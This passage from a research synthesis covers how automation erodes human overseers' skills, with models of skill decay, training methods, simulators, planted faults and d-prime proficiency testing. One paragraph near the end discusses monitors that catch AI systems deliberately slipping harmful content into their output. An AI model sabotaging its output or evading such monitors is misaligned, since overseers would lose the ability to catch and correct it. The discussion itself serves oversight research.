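There is little direct evidence on how much of experts' time goes on teaching and examining. Gan and Gan offer a rough parallel from academic publishing. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 60%. The list of reviewers more than doubled, helped by a new rule that people submitting papers must also review. But the number of more senior area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle. An employer that recruits trainees to relieve its overseers may likewise first need more of the overseers' time to teach and examine them.

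### The reliability paradox

The employer could avoid some of this expense by leaving part of the routine work to people, so that they practise on the job. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) calculates how much work they would need. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, uses an equation from *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), by the business-school researchers Singh, Ghosh and Dai.

Let *h* be the share of the work that passes through a person, and π the share of tasks on which the AI fails. People learn at a rate φ from the failures they handle, and lose skill at a rate γ through the work they leave to the AI. Then

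learning = φπh

loss = γ(1 − h)

Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose γ = 0.1 and φ = 1. If the AI fails on 10% of tasks, a person must stay involved in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 50%, of the work to maintain their current skill. If engineers cut failures to 1%, the share rises to 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 91%. This increase in the human involvement needed as the AI improves is the reliability paradox.

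Out of 1,000 tasks, the person now works on 909 instead of 500, but sees only nine failures instead of 50. There is then hardly any reason to have the AI. Bauer's own figures similarly imply that radiologists would have to read about 92% of scans without decisive help from the machine, and that software developers would have to stay involved in 75% of their work.

Bauer chose the values behind these percentages to be roughly the right size and did not estimate them from data. The high rate of skill loss for radiology rests partly on the colonoscopy study. Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the doctors' decline, and that a published correction to the study has since restored an omitted variable.

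In their equation, Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at least as good as the AI loses no skill. The equation therefore can't describe a master mariner who starts better than the ship's software and then gets worse from lack of practice, which is the sort of person Bainbridge worried about.

The equation also treats skill as all or nothing in the long run. *Three Ceilings* (2026), another paper that uses the equation, finds that the best policy is either to keep people involved in slightly more than the threshold share or to give up on the skill altogether. Practice below the threshold only delays the loss of skill, and practice far above it reduces output for no lasting benefit.

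Caosun and Aral (2026) use a different equation in *The Augmentation Trap* and reach a less severe conclusion. They assume that a person who leaves half the work to AI settles at half of their potential skill, so some practice preserves some ability. This seems closer to what happened to the airline pilots, whose hand-flying had become less precise but was mostly still usable.

#### If correct output also teaches

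The paradox depends mainly on the assumption that people learn only from failures. An overseer might also learn by carefully checking output that turns out to be right. Bauer extends the formula to allow for this. If checking a correct output teaches a fraction κ of what a failure teaches, the share becomes

h = γ / (φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ)

The table applies this to the same example.

| What a correct output teaches, compared with a failure | Share needed when the AI fails on 10% of tasks | Share needed when it fails on 1% |
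|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 48% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% |
| Just as much | 9% | 9% |

The paradox disappears completely only in the bottom row, but it is already very weak if experts learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure. Its strength therefore depends on this ratio, which nobody seems to have measured and which Bauer calls the most valuable quantity to estimate.

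Bauer suspects that checking correct output teaches very little, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% when the AI suggested a wrong answer. This is striking evidence that people follow bad advice, but the experiment didn't measure how much they learn from checking good advice. The airline pilots who navigated poorly without help are a better reason to doubt that checking teaches much, though they may have watched the flight computer more than they checked it.

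The formula also includes only live work. In a simulator, an instructor can stage a failure every ten minutes, however reliable the real system is, so overseers can get enough practice without taking back 91% of the job. But staged failures cost money, and the employer has to see some return on it.

### What a firm gains by keeping people involved

Singh and colleagues ask why a profit-seeking firm would involve people in work that AI does better. Suppose the AI gets 90 of every 100 tasks right when it is working, and a worker gets 60 right. Involving her lowers output today, but the firm accepts this loss because she has to do the work alone when the AI fails. If practice has raised her score to 70 by then, the firm gets ten more of every 100 tasks right.

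The model has two periods. In the second, a firm whose workers can't go elsewhere gives them no practice, because it has no later period in which to benefit. A manager who expects to leave next year has a similar incentive to withhold practice.

In the first period, this firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers. They are furthest below the AI's level, so in the model they gain most from each hour, and the extra pay that comes with their new skill is smaller. The firm stops giving a worker practice once they reach a target skill level. It lowers the target if it expects the AI to fail less often, but keeps it the same if it expects the AI to do better work and fail just as often, because a fallback is only useful during failures.

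The pattern can reverse when workers can change employers. Singh and colleagues imagine two firms that pay the same standard wage for a given level of skill, so each attracts staff by offering a job that teaches them more. This gives the firms reason to favour workers just below the AI's skill level. Involving these workers reduces output only slightly, since they are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill adds more to their future pay. Firms may even offer practice in the final period, purely to recruit.

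Workers' ability to change jobs can also reduce practice, because a trained worker may take her skill to a rival. If workers pay little attention to learning when they choose a job, firms provide no more practice than they would if nobody could leave, and usually less. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one trains its workers fully and the other doesn't train them at all. The firm that doesn't train earns about 4% more per worker, because it later employs people its rival has trained.

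Offering good practice may help an employer with six overseers recruit specialists who are hard to find, but it loses a large part of what it spent on practice each time one leaves. The employer may also be tempted to give the practice to its best overseers and neglect its beginners.

The model probably understates the value of practice in dangerous work. In the model, the firm loses only some output when the AI fails, whereas a real autonomous ship may run aground. The model also represents each worker's skill as a single number, so routine practice prepares workers for emergencies as well as emergency practice does, which real overseers can't count on.

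### Better checkers and weaker reserves

In that model, a worker below the AI's level is useful only as a fallback. Gan and Gan consider people whose skill is always useful because they check the same work as an automated checker, and both provide evidence about whether it contains an error. As the checker improves, it catches more of the errors a skilled person would have caught, so each hour of training prevents fewer misses. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will then buy less training.

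A simulation modelled three checkers of different quality, each of which worked for a long time and then failed. In every case, the organisation bore the full harm from missed errors, knew that its people would lose skill, and chose the cheapest combination of practice, training and errors.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
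|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works, but when it first fails, detection is 21.5% instead of 75.0%. People with no specialised training would detect about 13%, so the experts have lost almost all of their specialised skill. These figures come from a model with illustrative settings, not from a real organisation.

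If every error does the same amount of harm, it is rational for the organisation with the best checker to let its reserve shrink. Although the checker is down for a fifth of the time, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors over the whole simulation, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. It does worse only during the interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

Gan and Gan point out that an organisation that expected errors to arrive evenly would have too small a reserve if errors came mostly during interruptions. For example, a faulty update might disable the checker and introduce new bugs at the same time.

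The quick recovery in the table also depends on new training taking effect in the next period. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that training takes four periods to help and that people lose 10% of their ability in each. The organisation then has to start with 37% more ability than it needs, or it will fall short before the training takes effect. Retraining people after the automation fails is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a reserve of ability.

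Improving a tool could make experts more useful if only they can interpret its results. The simulation instead applies to checkers that do the same job as the person, which are probably common where an employer bought the checker to save that person's time.

### When is it too little?

Even if overseers get too little practice to stay proficient, more practice may cost their employer more than the failures it would prevent. Suppose the six overseers mishandle three of their 12 interventions a year, and an extra $300,000 of practice a year would reduce this to one. That would prevent two failures a year, so the practice is worth buying if each failure costs more than $150,000.

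If a failure costs $50,000 in total, skipping the practice is efficient, because the employer would be spending $300,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm. If a failure costs $400,000 but the employer bears only 30% of it, practice would prevent $800,000 of harm but save the employer only $240,000. The employer still declines, and so underinvests, because most of the harm falls on other people. If the employer bears the whole $400,000 but skips the practice because it has never tested its overseers and assumes they already mishandle only one intervention a year, it is making a mistake.

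Mistakes of this kind are easy to make because accounts record the savings from automation but not the loss of skill. The accounting firm whose staff depended on their software discovered the loss only when the software was gone. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a manager who sees savings on every line and is "not mistaken" about any of them, since the organisation keeps no account that would show the loss. The manager may be reasoning correctly from the figures, but the owners are still making a mistake if they would have paid to keep the skill had they known they were losing it.

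In other cases, managers allow too little practice because they don't expect to be there when the lost skill is needed. In an illustrative calculation by Caosun and Aral, a manager with a three-year horizon has a worker use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker ends up with 75% of her potential skill under the manager's policy, compared with 86% under her own. They call it an "augmentation trap" when such a policy leaves a worker worse off over her career than she would have been without AI.

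They also show that people can knowingly choose to lose skill. In their model, a worker who decides for herself may accept lower output in the long run because the early gains are worth more to her. She never falls into the trap, since she could have refused the AI. Employers also tend to ignore what skill is worth to the worker outside the job. An engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to protect her skill than one in a company town, because she can take it elsewhere.

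An organisation can detect far fewer errors when outsiders bear much of the harm. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%. Operators of autonomous vehicles may be in a similar position. When Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services in San Francisco, the people waiting for help bore much of the risk.

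Rivals can also gain from an employer's spending on training, by hiring its trained staff. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers would pay for portable training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned, so they could still be trained even if employers were reluctant to pay. This works less well where salary bands fix everyone's pay, as Singh and colleagues assume.

Better automation makes it harder to judge whether too little is spent on practice. If the 12 interventions a year fall to two, the same improvement in skill prevents only one failure every three years, and a failure has to cost at least $900,000 to justify the practice. The overseers also get less experience from live work, so keeping them equally skilled probably costs more. Letting their skill decline may then be efficient, unless the remaining failures are much worse than the ones the engineers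 eliminated. They might be, because Frizell and Weir expect automation to leave people the hardest situations.

Gaube and colleagues call for investment in overseers' abilities and for discussion of which abilities are worth maintaining. The public may reasonably want a reserve of these abilities even when an employer calculates that it isn't worth keeping, particularly since that calculation depends on how often rare failures happen, which an organisation can seldom learn from its own history. A minimum standard avoids the need to estimate that frequency. Gan and Gan work out the cost of requiring an organisation to detect at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, the rule adds no cost because the organisation already meets it. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of errors, practice and training, but the total is still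 about a third lower than with the intermediate checker.

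## Which learning opportunities keep overseers proficient

Uneventful shifts teach overseers little about rare failures, and a course can explain a failure without giving them practice in handling one. Several other methods look more promising, but most of the evidence for them comes from short experiments, often on students, that measured how well people performed that day rather than whether they kept the skill for years.

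### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues introduced the term "deliberate practice" in 1993, after comparing violinists at a music academy. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give four criteria for it:

- A qualified teacher trains the person individually and chooses something they can improve before the next lesson.
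- The teacher explains the goal, and the trainee can keep it in mind while practising.
- The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
- The trainee tries again, changing something each time, until the performance comes close to the goal.

Suppose an instructor notices that an overseer at a chemical plant acts on the first alarm she sees without checking a second gauge. He gives her a series of simulated faults in which the first alarm is misleading. After each attempt he shows her what she missed, and she keeps practicing until she checks the second gauge every time.

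Ordinary experience lacks most of this. Ericsson and Harwell use "naive practice" for simply doing a job as demands come up, and an overseer with fifteen years of quiet watches may have had little else. They use "purposeful practice" for working towards a definite goal without an expert teacher, which may be all a small group can manage in some months. A course may involve no practice, since someone can sit through a lecture on valve failures and pass a quiz without diagnosing one.

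Feedback matters partly because people can misjudge their own skill. The airline pilots Gillen found to be below the standard for their licence believed they were still highly skilled.

Psychologists disagree about how far deliberate practice explains why some people become better than others. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report that in their earlier analysis of 88 studies, deliberate practice accounted for 14% of the variance in people's performance. The share was 24% for games, 23% for music and only 1% for professions. Ericsson and Harwell replied that many of these studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, which included purposeful practice, the share rose to 29%, or 61% after they corrected for unreliable measurements.

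Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson kept changing his definition of deliberate practice, for example on whether a teacher must design it, and that he rejected studies he had once cited in support of his theory. The objection is fair because a theory is hard to test if its author can decide afterwards which studies count. The strict definition is still more useful to someone designing training, because loosely defined practice may include no feedback.

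The 1% figure is less discouraging for an employer than it looks, because both sides are trying to explain differences between people. In one study, for example, chess players needed anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours of practice to become masters. An employer instead wants to know whether the same overseer performs better with practice than without it. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can improve a person enormously. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a student who could recall 7 random digits learned to recall 79 after more than 200 hours of training. Still, the low figures are a good reason not to treat hours of practice as proof of proficiency.

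It is less clear that deliberate practice beats other training of the same length. *Simulations as a mode of clinical training in healthcare professions* summarises a meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional medical education. But Walsh (2014), in *Comment on "Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice"*, pointed out that trainees in one trial on spinal anaesthesia received deliberate practice in addition to the normal curriculum, so they may have done better simply because they had more teaching. Ng, Primiani and Orchanian-Cheff (2021), in *Rapid Cycle Deliberate Practice in Healthcare Simulation*, reviewed 23 studies of a version that alternates quickly between attempts and feedback. Trainees improved immediately, but it was unclear whether they did better than they would have with ordinary simulation.

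### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She wrote that if this suggestion is "laughable", the employer must provide a simulator. For failures that leave a little time to act, she recommended practising a manual response until it is automatic, so that the operator can stabilise the plant before working out what is wrong.

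The kind of simulator needed depends on the skill being taught. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures could teach people to recognise a fault from steady readings on a control panel. To teach them to recognise a fault from changing readings, the simulator has to show those changes. Training fast, accurate reactions requires a highly realistic simulator.

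No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Engineers may also not know how a system will behave during a fault they can foresee but have never seen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

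A general strategy for the overseer at the chemical plant might be to compare the alarm with an independent gauge, list the possible causes, and ask what else each cause would change. She then looks for those changes, and in the meantime takes only steps that are safe whichever cause is right. She can practise this on known faults and use it on unknown ones. Drilling a few familiar faults may not be enough, which Casner and colleagues suspected was a problem with the pilots' refresher training.

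### Handing control back for a while

Bainbridge's hands-on period has had some experimental testing. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) asked people to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch for failures in the software that handled the engine readings. Participants caught few of these failures in the first 40 minutes. Those who then did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures after the software resumed, for the rest of the 90-minute experiment. Detection improved whether everyone in a group took over or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

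Shorter periods of manual control worked less well. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), students repeatedly took manual control for five minutes at a time. They detected more faults and responded faster while they had control, but the benefit did not last once the automation resumed. Each condition had only nine students, so this is weak evidence that five minutes is too short.

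Both experiments measured attention within a session, so they don't show that ten minutes a shift would preserve an overseer's ability to run a plant. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies of systems that move work between people and machines as conditions change. People handled failures modestly better with these systems, by about 0.3 standard deviations. None measured whether people kept their skills long term, but two tested how well people did the work by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline, because the automation had done the critical parts of the task. An overseer who takes control only for the easy parts may lose skill in the same way.

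Ebbatson and *Flying the Needles* found a link between recent practice and better hand-flying among airline pilots, which is more relevant to keeping a skill. *Staying on Top of Automation* (Daeunert, 2024) gives another reason to work regularly without software. Daeunert, a former safety manager of Frankfurt's control tower, argues that controllers can recognise a wrong suggestion only if they know how the work is done without the software. He also warns that pressure to cut costs tends to reduce such practice.

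Overseers may also avoid hands-on practice themselves. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the software that monitors flight data. Employers could encourage practice by agreeing not to punish small deviations during sessions the overseer has announced beforehand. Overseers would probably also accept a fixed practice time each shift more easily than a handover triggered by a drop in performance, which Johnson found can feel like a reprimand.

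Live practice is risky, so overseers should do it in quiet periods, with a colleague ready to restore the automation. Some systems don't allow live practice, so their overseers need a simulator.

### How realistic a simulator has to be

In a simulator, an instructor can stage a dangerous failure safely, stop it halfway and repeat it. A simulator's fidelity is how closely it resembles the real system. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* reports that high fidelity is expensive and doesn't necessarily improve learning, and that simple simulators can work well for relatively simple cognitive tasks and procedures. *Decision-making during training of a Swedish navy command and control team* describes a scheme in which low-fidelity simulation builds knowledge, medium fidelity builds competence and high fidelity builds performance.

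Medicine has the most trials. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* combines 59 randomised studies and concludes that skills learned in simulation generally transfer to other settings, though results varied widely. Less realistic methods could also achieve the desired learning, especially with inexperienced trainees. Overseers are usually experienced people whose skills have faded, so they may need different training. There is also little evidence here on how long the benefit lasts. *The effect of simulator fidelity on procedure skill training* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 randomised studies comparing simple and realistic simulators, and 13 of them assessed trainees only once.

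In Arthur and colleagues' analysis of skill decay, people lost more skill when the later test differed from their training, which is some reason to make simulators realistic. A simulator should probably be most realistic in whatever the task depends on. An overseer practising diagnosis needs the same readings as in the control room, with the same delays and misleading labels, but a laptop can show her those. If she is practising bringing a ship into harbour, she needs a simulated ship that responds to the helm as slowly as the real one.

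A group can also hold exercises where it normally works. In *Authentic roles matter*, anaesthetists and intensive-care nurses felt they learned more from simulations in their own workplace than from simulations elsewhere. An earlier study of maternity staff found no such preference. Both studies relied on participants' own accounts, so neither shows which setting improves performance more.

### Planted faults

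Airport baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message tells the screener whether they found or missed the planted picture. A message also appears if the screener raises an alarm when nothing was planted. Airports use the results to train and test screeners.

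Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied why this might help. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the displays contained a T, and people tend to miss things that appear so rarely. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, and a message afterwards pointed it out. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. (The other students had a single block of extra displays halfway through, which worked about as well.)

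When students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each letter. A further experiment suggested that the planted letters helped mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. Planting faults may therefore keep overseers alert to the faults their employer expects, but do little to help them notice unexpected ones. The experiment also used many extra displays, which raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%.

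Planted faults have to look real, or people may learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of such images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

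Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because its operator would stop trusting it. The airport system largely avoids this problem because it plants weapons for screeners to find, rather than faults in the X-ray machine, and tells them straight away that a weapon was planted. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in an AI agent's output, which is closer to what Bainbridge warned against. An employer that does this should reveal each planted error promptly and keep it out of the agent's record of real mistakes. It must also ensure that a planted error can't do harm if the overseer approves it. Even then, some overseers may dismiss a real fault as another test.

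### Time on call and rehearsed failures

At Google, teams of engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running and take turns being on call for emergencies. Google's *Being On-Call* warns of "operational underload", in which engineers spend so long away from live systems that they become overconfident or underconfident, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. Google therefore keeps its teams small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. It also wants at least eight engineers in a team at a single site, or six at each of two sites, with two people on call at a time.

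Engineers may get no practice from a turn on call, because Google wants the typical day to pass without an incident. The company also runs troubleshooting exercises called the Wheel of Misfortune, and a yearly event in which staff spend several days rehearsing disasters and testing real systems. Google's chapter gives no figures on whether engineers who practice more handle incidents better, so it is evidence only of what an experienced company thinks is worthwhile.

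Six people who staff a control room around the clock would gain more from having to complete a minimum number of interventions of each kind, live or simulated, than from having to work a minimum number of shifts. A shift requirement would do little for them, since each is on watch every week anyway.

### Judging before the machine does

Overseers can also practise during ordinary work by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. For example, a radiologist could mark suspicious areas on a scan before the software shows its own, or a programmer could write down how she would fix a fault before reading an agent's plan. This makes them do the thinking they could skip if they only checked the machine's answer. It also stops that answer from becoming the starting point for theirs, and leaves a record of what they can do unaided.

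Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues on AI-assisted decisions suggests that designs of this kind reduce over-reliance, but that people may dislike them. This research concerns the decision at hand, so it is only indirect evidence that people will keep their skill. The feedback is also imperfect, because the machine may be wrong when it disagrees with the overseer. Where possible, the overseer should compare her judgement with what happened.

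The method takes time, so it doesn't suit decisions that an overseer must make in seconds. A programmer who gets 200 requests a day and needs five minutes to form her own view of each can't do this for all of them. Doing it for a random one in twenty would take 50 minutes a day.

### Reviewing interventions and near misses

If six overseers each handle about two interventions a year, each of them can study all 12. After every significant incident, Google's engineers write a report with a full timeline, focusing on events instead of blaming people. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours on average to handle, including this follow-up.

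An incident review is better practice if the person leading it reveals the information in the order it arrived and asks each overseer what she would do next, because the right response may seem obvious to people who already know how the incident ended. Overseers still don't practice carrying out the response this way, so the group should turn its most instructive cases into simulator exercises.

Reviews depend on people reporting problems. Daeunert describes operators who find a way around a fault and never report it, and others who stop reporting because nothing changes. The engineers then assume the fault is gone. He advises managers to answer the people who report problems, even if only to say that a solution will take time.

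### The Vincennes and high-reliability organisations

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an automated air-defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich writes in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) that the Navy responded by completely overhauling its training for Aegis cruiser crews and adopting many practices of "high-reliability organisations". The Navy evidently thought better training was part of the answer, but Dietterich doesn't describe the new exercises or compare crews before and after, so we can't tell from his account how much the training helped.

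Researchers use the term for organisations that run dangerous systems with very few errors. Dietterich summarises five practices that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified in 1999:

- These organisations study every known failure and near miss, and they take a lack of near misses as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They employ people with different kinds of expertise, who can offer more than one explanation for an event.
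- A small group of people always has a detailed understanding of what the system is doing.
- Teams practise dealing with surprises by combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- Anyone can stop operations, and news of a problem spreads widely in the hope that it reaches someone with the right knowledge.

Practising for surprises is the closest of these to what Bainbridge wanted for unknown faults. The organisations' record makes the case for copying all five look stronger than it is. The researchers chose organisations that made few errors and looked for what explained their success, but organisations that make many errors might do some of the same things. Some of the practices are also hard for a small group. Six overseers can review near misses and let anyone stop the system, but they can't easily rotate between jobs or cover a wide range of expertise.

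### Measures for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI agents combine several measures to keep their overseers attentive and skilled, but they report no tests of their own. The table lists their main organisational proposals beside the closest evidence, most of which comes from other kinds of work.

| What the employer does | Closest evidence |
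|---|---|
| Has overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand, but researchers did not assign them to practise |
| Rotates them between work with and without AI | Ten minutes of manual control improved later monitoring for Parasuraman and colleagues, but Jones found no lasting benefit from five |
| Plants known errors in the agent's output | Students got better at finding the letters that Becker and colleagues planted most often |
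| Trains overseers to question AI output and notice their own lapses | Training about automation bias made no difference to the aircrews that Mosier and colleagues studied |
| Enforces breaks and divides long tasks into shifts | Attention fades within about half an hour in laboratory vigilance tasks, which are much quieter than overseeing an agent |
| Chooses overseers with the right expertise and no stake in approval, and removes output targets | A theoretical argument only |

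Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how people oversee. If an overseer approves requests faster and faster without refusing more of them, she may have stopped reading them. The two new signals they propose are whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise and whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as she tires. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance. People may also change their behaviour to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open longer without reading it.

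Breaks, rotations and planted errors don't depend on an overseer noticing that her judgement has declined, so they can still work when training her to watch herself may not.

### A programme for six people

Suppose six overseers staff one seat around the clock, and each practises for four hours a month. That makes 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 hours a year. A full-time employee who works 46 weeks of 40 hours works 1,840 hours, so the practice takes about a sixth of one full-time post. The employer might divide it like this:

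| Activity | Hours a year each | Hours for all six | Who covers the live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing simulated faults with an instructor | 18 | 108 | The overseer on watch |
| Running the live system by hand | 12 | 72 | The overseer on watch, who stays in charge and can restore the automation |
| Reviewing interventions and near misses | 12 | 72 | The overseer on watch, who attends a repeat session |
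| Rehearsing a major failure in groups of three | 6 | 36 | The overseer on watch, who rehearses with the other group |
| **Total** | **48** | **288** | |

Simulated faults get the most time because diagnosis is a hard skill that probably fades quickly and seldom comes up in live work. A 90-minute session each month leaves time for about four faults, with feedback on each. An overseer would diagnose about 48 a year this way, but can expect only two interventions in live work. If there are four common kinds of fault, she can practise each every month. Planted faults and judging before the machine does aren't in the table because they happen during normal watches.

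This split is a judgement, because the experiments don't show which mix works best. If overseers can't safely run the live system by hand, those 72 hours should go to the simulator. Programmers who oversee AI agents can easily do real tasks unaided, and they can practise on old faults in their own code instead of in an elaborate simulator.

The 288 hours exclude the time colleagues spend teaching. Running the simulator sessions takes 108 hours. Each person also rehearses a major failure for three hours twice a year, and leading these rehearsals for both groups takes another 12 hours. If preparing the exercises takes 60 hours, the programme needs 468 hours in all, or about a quarter of a full-time post.

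Six people working 40 hours a week supply 240 hours, and staffing the seat around the clock takes 168. The remaining 72 hours a week add up to about 3,700 a year. If each person is away for six weeks a year because of holidays or illness, those absences take up 1,440 hours and leave about 2,300, which is plenty for the programme.

If one person leaves, the other five have only about 460 hours a year left after covering the seat and their own absences. Their practice, with the teaching and preparation, would take about 400 of these. The remaining 60 wouldn't cover handovers, which take more than 270 hours a year at three 15-minute handovers a day. The employer should arrange outside cover before anyone leaves, or let a manager run the system for fewer hours until a replacement is ready.

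## How proficiency is tested and what rules require

An employer that runs this programme will end the year with a record of 288 hours of practice, but the record won't show whether any of the six overseers can handle a fault without the automation. A test can show this if it covers the right task under the right conditions. Some regulators require such tests, and some count hours or landings. The European Union's rules on AI require competence but don't specify how to maintain it.

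### What a test has to measure

Gan and Gan advise an employer to first state which errors its people must catch, how soon, and what information they would still have if the software failed. At the chemical plant, the employer might require the overseer to recognise a loss of cooling within five minutes from the gauges alone. The test should then give her only the gauges. If the diagnostic software is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, the test should include them, because that is when she will have to work without it.

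The test also has to count false alarms. An overseer who calls every set of readings a fault will catch all the faults, but she will shut the plant down every day. Suppose an employer shows its staff recordings of the gauges, some normal and some containing a fault. One overseer catches 90% of the faults but raises the alarm on 40% of the normal recordings. Another catches 80% and raises the alarm on only 5%. The second overseer is much better at telling faults from normal readings, but he would score worse on a test that counted only the faults caught.

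### The sensitivity index

Psychologists combine both rates in one number, the sensitivity index, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The index assumes that an overseer gives each recording a score for how suspicious it looks and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Her scores for normal recordings form a bell curve, and her scores for faulty ones form another, higher up the scale but overlapping the first. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. Becoming more skilled moves the peaks apart, while becoming more cautious only lowers her threshold, so she catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

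The formula is

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of false alarms)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, namely the point that has that percentage of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. The jumpy overseer has a d′ of 1.53 and her colleague has one of 2.49. Someone who guesses scores 0, however often she raises the alarm.

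Gan and Gan work out the d′ that people need to catch 90% of errors while raising false alarms on 5% of clean cases:

d′ = 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926

(The last digit differs from a hand calculation because of rounding.) They compare this with the simulated organisation that has the intermediate checker. Its people catch 50% of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, for a d′ of 1.645.

The model compares amounts of skill by squaring d′, because the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. The 90% target requires 2.926², or 8.56, and the organisation has 1.645², or 2.71. People without specialised training would supply 0.25 of each total, which leaves 8.31 units of trained skill required and 2.46 available. To go from catching half the errors to catching nine in ten, the organisation would need about 3.4 times as much trained skill. That doesn't mean 3.4 times as many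 hours of training, since nobody knows how many hours a unit takes.

The organisation can reduce the skill requirement by accepting more false alarms while its software is down. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same people catch 78.9% of errors instead of 50%, and reaching the 90% target takes 4.26 units of trained skill instead of 8.31. The chemical plant would have to stop and investigate one in five normal readings, which it could perhaps do for a night but hardly for a month.

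AI safety researchers design checks on AI systems that might deliberately slip something harmful into their output. These checks need a much stricter target because a single success could cause serious damage. Catching 99% of such attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate takes 15.5 units, more than six times what the organisation has. Gan and Gan conclude that the organisation would have to rely more on other protections, such as a second checker or a delay.

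Testing whether an expert can take over a system requires different measures from testing whether she can sort good cases from bad. When a master brings a ship into harbour by hand, the examiner has to measure how far she strays from the channel and how long she takes.

### Testing people with and without the machine

Employers can learn more by repeating the test with the checker switched on. In the same example, people who use the checker catch 91.1% of errors, a d′ of 2.993. The square of that is 8.96, which is 6.25 more than the square of their unaided d′. Employers can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If the square of its d′ is also 6.25, people are getting everything they can from it.

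If the checker alone scores 6.25 but adds only 4 to what people achieve unaided, some of its ability is being wasted. People may be deferring to the checker when their own judgement is better, which is automation bias, or they may be relying on the same clues as the checker, so that one adds little to the other. The numbers don't show which of these is the cause. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" also loses some information.

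Retesting the checker on recent work can reveal that it has stopped detecting certain errors although it still appears to be running, which Gan and Gan call a silent failure. They present all these measurements as a proposal, not a validated standard. The arithmetic also assumes that both bell curves have the same width, which an examiner can check by asking people how confident they are in each answer.

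### How many test cases a small team needs

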